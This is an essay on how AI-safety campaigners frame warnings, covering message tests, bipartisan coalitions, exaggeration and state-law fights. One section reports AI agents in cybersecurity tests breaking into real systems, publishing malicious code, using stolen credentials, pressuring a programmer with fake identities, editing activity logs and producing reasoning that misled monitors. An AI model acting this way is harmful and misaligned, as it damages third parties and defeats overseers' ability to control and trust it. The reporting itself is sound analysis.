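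Campaigners are basing further advice on these few results. Safe to Say tests messages on 17 simulated audiences, including politicians' staff, journalists and parts of the public, and cites both the American and British studies among its evidence. It describes its method as a way to screen out bad messages, not as a poll. But it wrongly describes Trippenbach and colleagues' test on 1,063 Americans as covering the groups from their separate five-country survey. A reader who believed this would think researchers had already tested the messages on the people most likely to act.

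A better trial would include a control group that reads no message, offer everyone something real to join, and check six months later who was still taking part. It need not be expensive, since Social Change Lab budgeted only $13,175 to recruit participants for its experiments.

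## Messages that reach conservatives and liberals

Until January 2029, a federal AI law needs President Trump's signature or enough votes from both parties to override his veto. Campaigners in Washington therefore need arguments that both conservatives and liberals accept. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious looked for such arguments using dial tests, in which focus-group participants turn a dial to record their moment-by-moment reactions to a script.

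### The dial tests of July and August 2026

Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. Its researchers expected that a script would have to begin with problems people already worried about, use the credibility this earned to raise catastrophic risks, and only then turn to regulation. They report that the story they ended up with works with men and women of both ideologies. It has four parts, in this order:

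1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Government action, because the leading companies are not taking safety seriously.

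The last part contains six policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The United States would tighten its export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

In July, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaigner for one of these policies may therefore not need to mention extinction. Soares wants people to hear about extinction because he wants much more than these policies, so this result doesn't refute him. A company could obey all six and still try to build superintelligence.

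Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Even in August, they accepted government regulation only grudgingly. Liberals liked the measures too, but some feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

The July script's argument for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but it failed with conservatives, even though Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024.

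For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real event. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

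Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals. Participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and specific episodes of *Star Trek*.

One possible reason is that an admission is more believable than a prediction. Altman's warnings about the future may help sell his product, but he had little to gain from announcing "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The incident is still some way from extinction. According to OpenAI, the models were trying to obtain the solution to a test, and nobody died. The incident shows that an AI system can pursue a goal in ways its developers did not intend, which is only one step in Yudkowsky's argument.

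### Why the incident may not explain the change

Engagious credits the Hugging Face story with "a sizable persuasive effect", but the researchers changed at least three things in the script between the two rounds.

| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| AI's effect on people | It makes them "dumber" | It is "dehumanizing" |
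| Likeness to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

The complaint that AI makes people dumber had done poorly because people who used AI did not think this was happening to them. The complaint about dehumanisation scored much better and came early in the script, so it may have made listeners more receptive to what followed. Admitting that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film could also have disarmed sceptics, even without the reference to Hugging Face. If conservatives disliked hearing from technology executives, anything that replaced Musk, Altman and Amodei might have done better.

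Engagious also did not randomly assign people to the scripts. Everyone in July heard the old script and everyone in August heard the new one, so differences between the two groups, or in the news they had been reading, could look like an effect of the script. Engagious does not report the number of participants or their scores in its summary, but focus groups are usually small. Suppose ten conservatives took part in each round, and four found catastrophe plausible in July and seven in August. If the two scripts worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than a third of the time.

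The summary also doesn't mention a trial of the four parts in a different order. The script may have worked because it moved from present to future problems, or because it contained a frightening true story that would have worked just as well at the beginning. Campaigners could find out fairly cheaply by randomly assigning several hundred conservatives to hear either the executives or the incident, with every other word the same. They could test the order in the same way.

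Engagious wrote as an ally of the safety side and tested a weak version of the opposing case. Participants heard a "techno-optimistic" script and didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for their children. The industry would probably use better arguments to persuade conservatives, such as the danger of losing to China.

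### Whether the messenger matters

An experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, suggests that the choice of messenger often makes little difference, though campaigners should choose carefully if conservatives rejected the July warning because of who gave it. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, that it consumes huge amounts of energy, or nothing. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist.

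People then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered their ratings by about 28 points when a scientist delivered it and by about 30 when a journalist did. The positive message raised them by between 20 and 21 points with either messenger. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger reliably affected only people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, one difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

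This is consistent with the dial tests. The journalist in the experiment was reporting on scientists' findings, so both messengers relied on the same authority, and neither stood to gain from being believed. Altman and Amodei do stand to gain, and conservatives may have noticed that. A better test for AI campaigners would compare an executive with someone like a pastor or a retired general and report the results by party.

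In the same experiment, people who read about AI's energy use also became roughly 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. This result is more encouraging for coalition builders because it shows that concern about one present harm can spread into wider unease, as Sherman hopes it will when he starts with a family's local data centre. But people who expect AI to be bad for humanity don't necessarily expect it to cause extinction.

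### Purity and patriotism

Campaigners can also keep the facts the same and appeal to different values. Psychologists have found that conservatives tend to care more than liberals about purity, authority and loyalty to their own group, and less about compassion and fairness. *Which Moral Foundations Predict Willingness to Make Lifestyle Changes* found the same pattern among Americans. But of the three conservative values, only purity helped predict who was willing to change their habits for the climate, and it was a weaker predictor than compassion or fairness.

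The largest relevant test is also about climate change. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 messages and short writing exercises on 31,324 Americans, with a control group that saw none. They then offered everyone ways to help, some with real consequences, such as giving money to an environmental group or writing a letter that the researchers would deliver to their representative.

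One exercise treated America's parks and monuments as sacred and described global warming as tainting them. It raised financial support, measured as donations combined with promises to leave banks that invest in fossil fuels, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Among Republicans the increase was 7 points, with a margin of error of 2 to 11. Most of the other messages had little effect on Republicans.

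A second exercise presented protecting the environment as patriotic because it would preserve the American way of life. This was the most effective exercise for getting people to write to their representatives. In the control group 41% did so, and the reported effect implies that about 47% did after the patriotic exercise. But that figure covers participants of all parties, and the researchers called this part of their analysis exploratory, so it is only weak evidence that appeals to patriotism would persuade conservatives to act.

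The most effective message overall said that climate campaigns had succeeded before and that taking part would make people happier. It appealed to neither value, and it raised public advocacy, such as sharing information or promising to join a march, by 10 points. It was also the most effective message for getting Democrats to take public and political action. Extinction warnings seldom include anything similar, and campaigners against superintelligence have fewer past victories to cite.

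It is unclear how long such effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to draw a conclusion. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* found that people who received moral arguments took civic and political action at a 34% higher rate than a control group. They recorded at least one such action on 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group.

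Reframing an issue often has no effect. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of research on presenting environmental problems as health problems, identified six studies of people's intentions to live more sustainably. None found that health messages worked better than messages about the environment or national security, or than no message. Randomised trials of people's willingness to campaign generally found no difference either.

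Researchers would have to repeat the purity and patriotism exercises with AI to know whether the results hold. For AI, the obvious appeal to purity is the fear that machines will degrade or replace what is human. But when Engagious tested the word "dehumanizing", it worked slightly better on liberals than on conservatives, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory. An appeal to national security may work better on the right, since Trump voters were among the few Americans who liked messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction.

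### The Pro-Human Declaration and Assembly

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has made the biggest attempt to unite left and right on AI, centred on the fear of machines replacing people. In March 2026 it launched *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), also called the Human Statement, whose signers reject a "race to replace" people as workers, carers, companions and decision-makers. Coalition members wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). FLI also announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, which began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

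Many of the declaration's 33 principles concern present harms, such as chatbots that form emotional attachments with children, and others appeal to family, faith and liberty. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America on one side, and the Institute for Family Studies and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals on the other. By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, though FLI's list of organisations repeats several names and includes some very small businesses.

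The coalition has so far kept its demands on existential risk, although Leicht predicted that a broad coalition would drop them. One principle repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence from FLI's 2025 statement. Another would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. Organizations that sign, such as teachers' unions, endorse both principles.

Some signers evidently care much more about other parts of the declaration. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, said it supported "the spirit" of the principles and added its own statement with eight policies on matters such as collective bargaining, training and copyright. None of the eight mentions superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman also signed, although in November 2025 he had announced a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He might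 reply that the declaration allows superintelligence once experts agree that it is safe, but Yudkowsky probably has a different future in mind. Signing also required no sacrifice from these groups, because they did not have to choose which of the 33 principles to give up in a negotiation.

On 15 September 2026 FLI held a day-long Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, with Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon as its best-known speakers. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists actors, religious leaders and child-safety advocates among the other speakers, including parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the two agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington was doing too little about it. The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat,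 backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

Bannon's presence shows that a conservative can call for limits on AI and keep his standing with part of the right. But he does not speak for the Republican Party's leaders. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both publicly opposed a slowdown the weekend before the Assembly.

### Global control and China

Many conservatives suspect the warnings are a pretext for giving somebody power. In September 2026, after leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown, the conservative columnist David Strom argued that they wanted a cartel too big for the government to let fail. Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, adds that Democrats would rescue the companies in return for deciding what AI presents as true. He compares the alarm to the COVID-19 pandemic, when, in his view, the authorities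 used fear to make people accept things they would normally refuse.

This is close to Andreessen's complaint about Baptists and bootleggers, with a fear of censorship added. It may also explain the July dial tests. People who already think Altman and Amodei want regulation for their own benefit will take another warning from them as confirmation. Strom does see dangers in AI, but he considers runaway machines a distraction from more serious ones, the first of which is totalitarian control of information. A campaigner could probably interest him in a rule against using AI to control what people know.

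Others on the right worry about world government. The New American, a magazine linked to the anti-communist John Birch Society, ran two articles that month whose headlines expressed this suspicion. Kyrylenko (2026), in *The “Rogue AI” Scare*, suggested there might be a "new globalist push", and Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control.

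Republican leaders mostly talk about China. Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, an outcome he called "a threat to every single American". He also said that the companies should police their own safety. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", NPR reports.

If campaigners ask for an American ban on superintelligence, conservatives will say that China will carry on developing it. A treaty that also binds China would answer that objection, but it would require the sort of global authority that The New American's readers fear.

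The dial tests suggest that the objection about China is easier to answer. Conservatives were more worried than liberals that China would get hold of chips and use them against the United States, and some conservative men feared that if America regulated its own companies, nothing would restrain China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so for at least a few people, fear of China was a reason to want a treaty. Their support might weaken once they heard that inspectors would have to visit American data centres too.

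### Whether AI will divide voters as climate change did

Climate change was once less partisan in the United States. In Gallup's polls from the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two in five Republicans. That year Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a Republican former Speaker, appeared together in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. Gingrich later disowned the advertisement.

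The advertisement is a discouraging precedent for Sanders and Bannon, because two famous opponents agreed in public and their parties still moved apart. Goldwert and colleagues tested a message about politicians and experts from both sides supporting climate action. In their full sample, it was not the most effective message for any kind of advocacy.

Ordinary voters have not yet split over AI in the same way. In the Pew survey of June 2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about it. In February 2026, FLI asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between an AI future with humans in charge, strong limits and accountable companies, and one with fast progress and few rules. The first was chosen by 89% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% of those who had voted for Trump.

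That 16-point gap is too large to be mostly chance, but both figures are large majorities. FLI, which campaigns for the first vision, wrote both descriptions and included so many popular ideas in the first that a voter could have chosen it just to protect children. The two surveys also asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether the parties are drifting apart. To measure a trend, pollsters would have to ask both parties' voters the same question every few months.

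FLI also conducted its poll before the most partisan period so far. In September, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and a prominent Democrat endorsed a pause. If voters take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from leaders they trust, as they seem to have done with climate change, Republicans may become less worried over the next year or two, however the technology develops.

Some advocates may be speeding up that division. Gage says groups such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together aim to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. This is a sensible way to win Democratic primaries and may have helped in November. But an issue that belongs to one party becomes harder for the other to support, and Al Gore's long association with the climate cause probably hurt it among Republicans. The Public First network wanted both parties to own the issue and backed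 candidates in each, though most of the Republicans it supported lost.

Data centres are the main exception. Trump has consistently promoted them, yet Gage found that populists on the right joined populists on the left in voting against them. These voters had a building site nearby and could judge it for themselves. Few people can check a claim about superintelligence that way, so voters are more likely to rely on their party when judging one.

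## Exaggerated and accurate warnings

People who cannot check a claim about superintelligence have to decide whether to trust the person making it. An advocate risks losing that trust if she exaggerates, leaving listeners more certain or more alarmed than the evidence justifies. She might present a disputed risk as certain, name a date the evidence can't support, describe an experiment without its conditions, or inflate a harm because it does well in message tests. Understatement is the opposite error, and at least one AI company has had to correct it.

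### "Everyone dies" and what researchers estimate

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents extinction as certain, but AI researchers are much less sure. In the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares compared with their Harvard audience, researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, so some must have given much higher figures.

These numbers don't directly contradict the title, because it starts with "if". Yudkowsky and Soares describe what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, while the researchers estimated the overall risk, including futures in which nobody builds one. Someone who sees a 20% chance that a company will build a superintelligence with today's methods, and an 80% chance of extinction if it does, would put the risk from this route at 16% (0.2 × 0.8). But a researcher who gave the median answer could agree with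 the title only if she thought there was at most a 5% chance that anyone would build one, and probably few of them think the chance is that low.

The title therefore exaggerates what the field believes, though not what its two authors believe. A better line that Soares recommends in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." It is as frightening as the title, but the listener knows she is hearing one person's estimate. An advocate could add that the typical researcher in 2023 put the risk at about one in 20, which is still extraordinary for a technology companies are racing to build.

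### The date in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI systems that take over their own development during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kill everyone by 2030. In November 2025 they clarified in a note that they did not know when such systems would arrive. They had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

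A forecaster's most likely year for an event can still be quite unlikely, which a reader who sees only the title *AI 2027* will not guess. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees only a 33% chance that human-level AI will arrive by the end of that year. Her median, the point at which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029.

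Newspapers then exaggerated the revision. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo's team had moved its date for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The team, AI Futures Project, responded to a nearly identical Guardian article and several others in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that reporters had compared the most likely year from an old forecast with the median from a new one, and that some had credited Kokotajlo with results that used his colleague Eli Lifland's assumptions. Even so, Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

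Within ten months the team's forecasts had moved most of the way back. The table shows Kokotajlo's forecasts, but not all the rows are comparable because he changed the milestone he was forecasting.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2030 |
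| April 2026 | AI can replace a company's software engineers | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | AI can replace a company's researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI can replace a company's researchers | Likely during 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. The November change rested largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

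In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. They reasonably treat this as a reason to expect superhuman AI researchers sooner, but it is also a reason to be cautious about any date their methods produce. A near date also helps their case for pausing AI development.

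An advocate who told a legislator in 2025 that superintelligence was coming in 2027 would have looked foolish that winter and prescient the following autumn, though the evidence justified neither impression. She could instead have said that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that governments should prepare for that possibility. The AI Futures team has held this view throughout, and advocates who repeat it will not be embarrassed if the team revises its forecast again.

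The AI 2027 team checks its own forecasts better than most forecasters do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised that estimate to 75%.

### When AI agents broke into real systems

Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026, like OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, gave advocates real events to cite. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and the company reported a fourth incident in September. In each case, Anthropic was testing whether a Claude model could break into a fictional computer network and find hidden information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the set-up.

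Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get code. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for money for a phone number, failed, and found a free email provider instead. Early on, it had written in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

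Some coverage separated the events from these conditions. TechSpot opened by saying that the models "went rogue and hacked three organizations", and only later explained that they were doing hacking exercises without their public safeguards and under instructions that described a simulation. A headline in the AI Incident Database entry on the case describes AI models "breaking out of their cages". OpenAI's models had done that by exploiting an unknown flaw, but Claude had used a connection that people had left open.

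The September assessment contains a number that is even easier to misuse. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The exercise had no permitted solution, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. A campaigner who claimed that the model attacks people four times out of five would be leaving out these conditions. Two newer models acted harmfully in about a third of runs. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use.

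Anthropic's first account understated the problem. In July it blamed the incidents more on a faulty set-up than on misaligned models, reasoning that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that they should not have relied so heavily on what it wrote about its beliefs.

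They also revised the most reassuring detail of the July report. One model had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real, and Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign. In most of the reruns, the model kept attacking.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with nothing to sell, found similar behaviour in its own tests. That makes it hard to believe the companies were staging a stunt to show off how powerful their tools were, as Pinsent Masons noted some commentators suspected. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into accepting malicious code, but the programmer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it found no resulting real-world harm.

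These cases are reported examples of several problems that had previously been conjecture. AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, without anyone intending it, because doing so seemed to help with an assigned task. An agent has also tried to deceive real people for the same reason. A model's reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, but about half when researchers hid the reasoning.

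The incidents do not show that AI systems have started pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign of this in its four cases, and no coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. The last two findings do not extend to AISI's tests, where an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and left instructions that other agents later used. But that agent was still trying to solve the exercise. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which describes the problem better than "rogue".

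The incidents also do not show when superintelligence will arrive or that it would kill everyone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, although METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An advocate can accurately say that today's models sometimes cause harm their developers did not intend or foresee, and that the developers' tests failed to predict it. That warning is serious on its own, but it does not establish most of the argument that superintelligence would cause extinction.

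### Ng's complaint about message testing

Andrew Ng, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. His evidence is a large British study, apparently the Social Change Lab trial, in which messages about extinction did badly and messages about environmental harm did well. He expects a flood of messages about the environment and AI in warfare as a result.

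Ng's main example is data centres. He writes that the public already thinks their environmental impact is far worse than it is, and that obstructing them would hurt the environment because they are so efficient. He gives no figures for either claim, so readers cannot tell whether the public is wrong, or by how much. He also has an interest in the outcome, as the founder of an AI education company and a supporter of federal preemption.

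Some campaigners choose their subjects the way Ng describes. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend leading with everyday harms, although extinction warnings moved them to act. They can reply that these harms are real and that choosing which true worry to mention first is not deception. A doctor who wants a teenager to stop smoking may truthfully warn that it stains teeth, instead of talking about lung cancer, because teenagers care about their teeth.

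The reply works only if the campaigner keeps checking the facts. A message test measures how people react to a harm, not how large the harm is. If residents respond strongly to a warning about their wells, a campaigner has a strong incentive to quote the highest estimate of water use she can find and little incentive to look for a more accurate one. Industry groups face the same temptation when they advertise their bills as protection for children.

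### Schneider's double ethical bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the dilemma in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. As scientists, he said, he and his colleagues had to include "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings, they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and so a lot of media coverage. To get it, he said, they had to "offer up scary scenarios", simplify, and make "little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, and he hoped that meant being both.

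Critics have often quoted the part about scary scenarios without that last sentence. In a 1996 reply, Schneider complained that the economist Julian Simon had gone further and quoted him as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. Simon told the newsletter's editor that the line was wrong, but defended a shortened version of the real quotation.

Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) was still correcting the record nine years later. One reader saw no real difference between the short and full versions of Schneider's quote, and thought both supported unethical behaviour. The reader has a point about the middle of the passage, where Schneider presents playing down doubts as something scientists have to do. But Schneider said he was expressing disdain for a media system that gives nobody time for caveats, and his last sentence is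 hard to read as advice to mislead.

Schneider also proposed two practical remedies, which his critics usually left out. One was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. For AI, an advocate might ask whether people would board a plane if half its engineers thought it had at least a 5% chance of crashing. The other was to write at several lengths, from articles to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could read about the doubts in a longer one. He wanted scientists to separate what might happen and how likely it is from what to do about it, which depends on people's values.

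*The best case for worst case scenarios* (Gavin, 2019) opens with another of Schneider's sayings, that "end of the world" and "good for you" are the two least likely outcomes. This is sensible for climate change, where the damage can range from mild to severe. Yudkowsky believes superintelligence would be closer to all or nothing, and a rule of thumb from another field cannot show whether he is right.

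### A test for selective emphasis

Every short message leaves something out, so omission alone does not make a message misleading. Emphasis misleads when it gives listeners a false belief relevant to what the speaker is asking them to do. For example, a campaigner who mainly fears extinction would mislead a mother at a school gate if their emphasis gave her such a belief.

- He asks her to support an age limit for chatbots and talks only about chatbots. What he says is true, and the law would do what he says. Learning about his other fear would probably not change her answer, so he has not misled her.
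- He asks her to sign a petition for "safe AI" that would also ban the training of larger models, and again talks only about chatbots. Every sentence may be true, but she has a false idea of what she is signing.
- He asks her to join his organisation, which spends most of its money campaigning against superintelligence. He has to tell her so, because she is deciding whether to support that work.
- He warns her that a planned data centre will empty the town's wells, although he has read that it will use little water. He is lying, however good his motives are.

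Soares's own, stricter test is whether the speaker has communicated "the real core of the situation and its direness", as the speaker sees it. The age-limit campaigner would fail because he kept quiet about what worries him most. The test suits a policy adviser whom a senator relies on to tell her what to worry about, since anything the adviser holds back could distort her priorities, but it is too strict for someone collecting signatures for a single law.

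Ng looks at motive instead, asking whether a group's position is consistent or just shifts to whatever currently sways the public. This may help a listener decide whom to trust, but an opportunist's claim can still be true. Listeners can learn more from what a campaigner does when a popular statistic turns out to be wrong.

### What fear and false alarms do to an audience

Frightening messages generally work. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, covering more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest 0.29 standard deviations. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. They were also more effective at prompting a single action than a repeated one, so they are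 better suited to getting people to sign a petition than to sustaining a movement.

Much of this research concerns health, where people can often follow the advice on their own, such as by getting vaccinated. No one can prevent superintelligence on their own. An extinction warning that ends by naming a particular bill and giving a legislator's phone number is closer to the messages that worked than one that ends by predicting that everyone will die.

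Exaggerated certainty can also discourage people. *Navigating the climate change minefield*, by Johnstone and Stickles, reports that more Americans now believe climate catastrophe is inevitable than doubt climate change, and that this belief is the main reason people give for opposing climate action. This shows that people can accept the worst forecast and conclude that there is no point in acting, though it doesn't prove that alarming messages caused the belief. An advocate who says that superintelligence will certainly arrive in 2027 implies that people have no choice, whereas "If anyone builds it" at least implies that they could decide not to build it.

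The best evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms, presumably because residents had learned to ignore warnings. AI campaigners may find it harder to regain trust than forecasters, who can do so by correctly warning of the next storm. No one would survive to see an extinction warning proved right, so missed dates and misquoted experiments are the only parts of a campaigner's record that the public can check.

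Even so, a false alarm is not as bad as a missed catastrophe. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse, while criminal courts demand strong proof to avoid convicting innocent people. Price thinks warnings about AI should be treated like possible heart attacks.

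Ng would answer that false alarms can also cause deaths. He blames exaggerated fear of nuclear power for millions of deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources. He gives no source for the number, but the principle is sound, and a worldwide halt to AI would also do harm, such as delaying medical treatments. Price's rule still gives governments a good reason to act on a 5% risk of extinction, but it doesn't justify advocates calling that risk a certainty, just as a doctor who admits every patient with chest pain shouldn't tell them all that they are having a heart attack.

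## What coalitions have won in elections and law

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The ban's opponents ranged from Steve Bannon to the main trade union federation. Since then, groups worried about AI have campaigned in a national election and helped pass two state laws on catastrophic risk.

### The fight over state AI laws

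The House of Representatives passed the budget bill in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. This preemption was unusual because Congress had no rules of its own to replace the state ones. Supporters argued that 50 sets of laws would burden start-ups and help China. In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the ban a condition for states to receive some federal broadband money.

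Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators objected to the budget clause blocking state AI laws, many of them to defend states' right to govern themselves. Parents' groups wanted rules on chatbots, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against copying their voices. AI safety groups wanted to protect California and New York bills on the most powerful models. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, had voted for the budget without noticing the clause. She turned against the clause because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. She did not mention extinction, but safety groups could have made the same argument.

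Cruz then tried to divide his opponents by offering Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a five-year ban that would spare laws on children's online safety and artists' voices, as long as those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Anton Leicht expects coalitions to break up over offers like this one, which gave two groups most of what they wanted and safety groups nothing. Blackburn accepted, but withdrew a day later after other opponents of the ban complained that the exemptions were too weak.

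After the deal collapsed, senators had little reason to defend the clause. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The 99 votes to remove it therefore overstate how many senators opposed preemption. Still, the coalition won, and its victory left states free to pass laws on catastrophic risk, although most of its members had been fighting for something else.

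Republican leaders revived preemption that autumn and tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers in the order to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety and most of those on data centres. The order named no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

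In 2026 the industry also tried to change who sat in Congress. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs spending to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. In November, Leading the Future, the largest industry network, still wanted a single federal law. From January 2027, supporters of preemption will need Democratic votes to pass one.

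### Spending in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent more than $70 million on the 2026 congressional elections, though trackers differ on the exact total. Gage's figure of $72.3 million comes from Transformer's tracker, which takes data from Federal Election Commission filings every six hours, according to *About This Tracker*. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a total of $79 million from a tracker by the writer Molly White. Both figures predate the last reports, due on 3 December.

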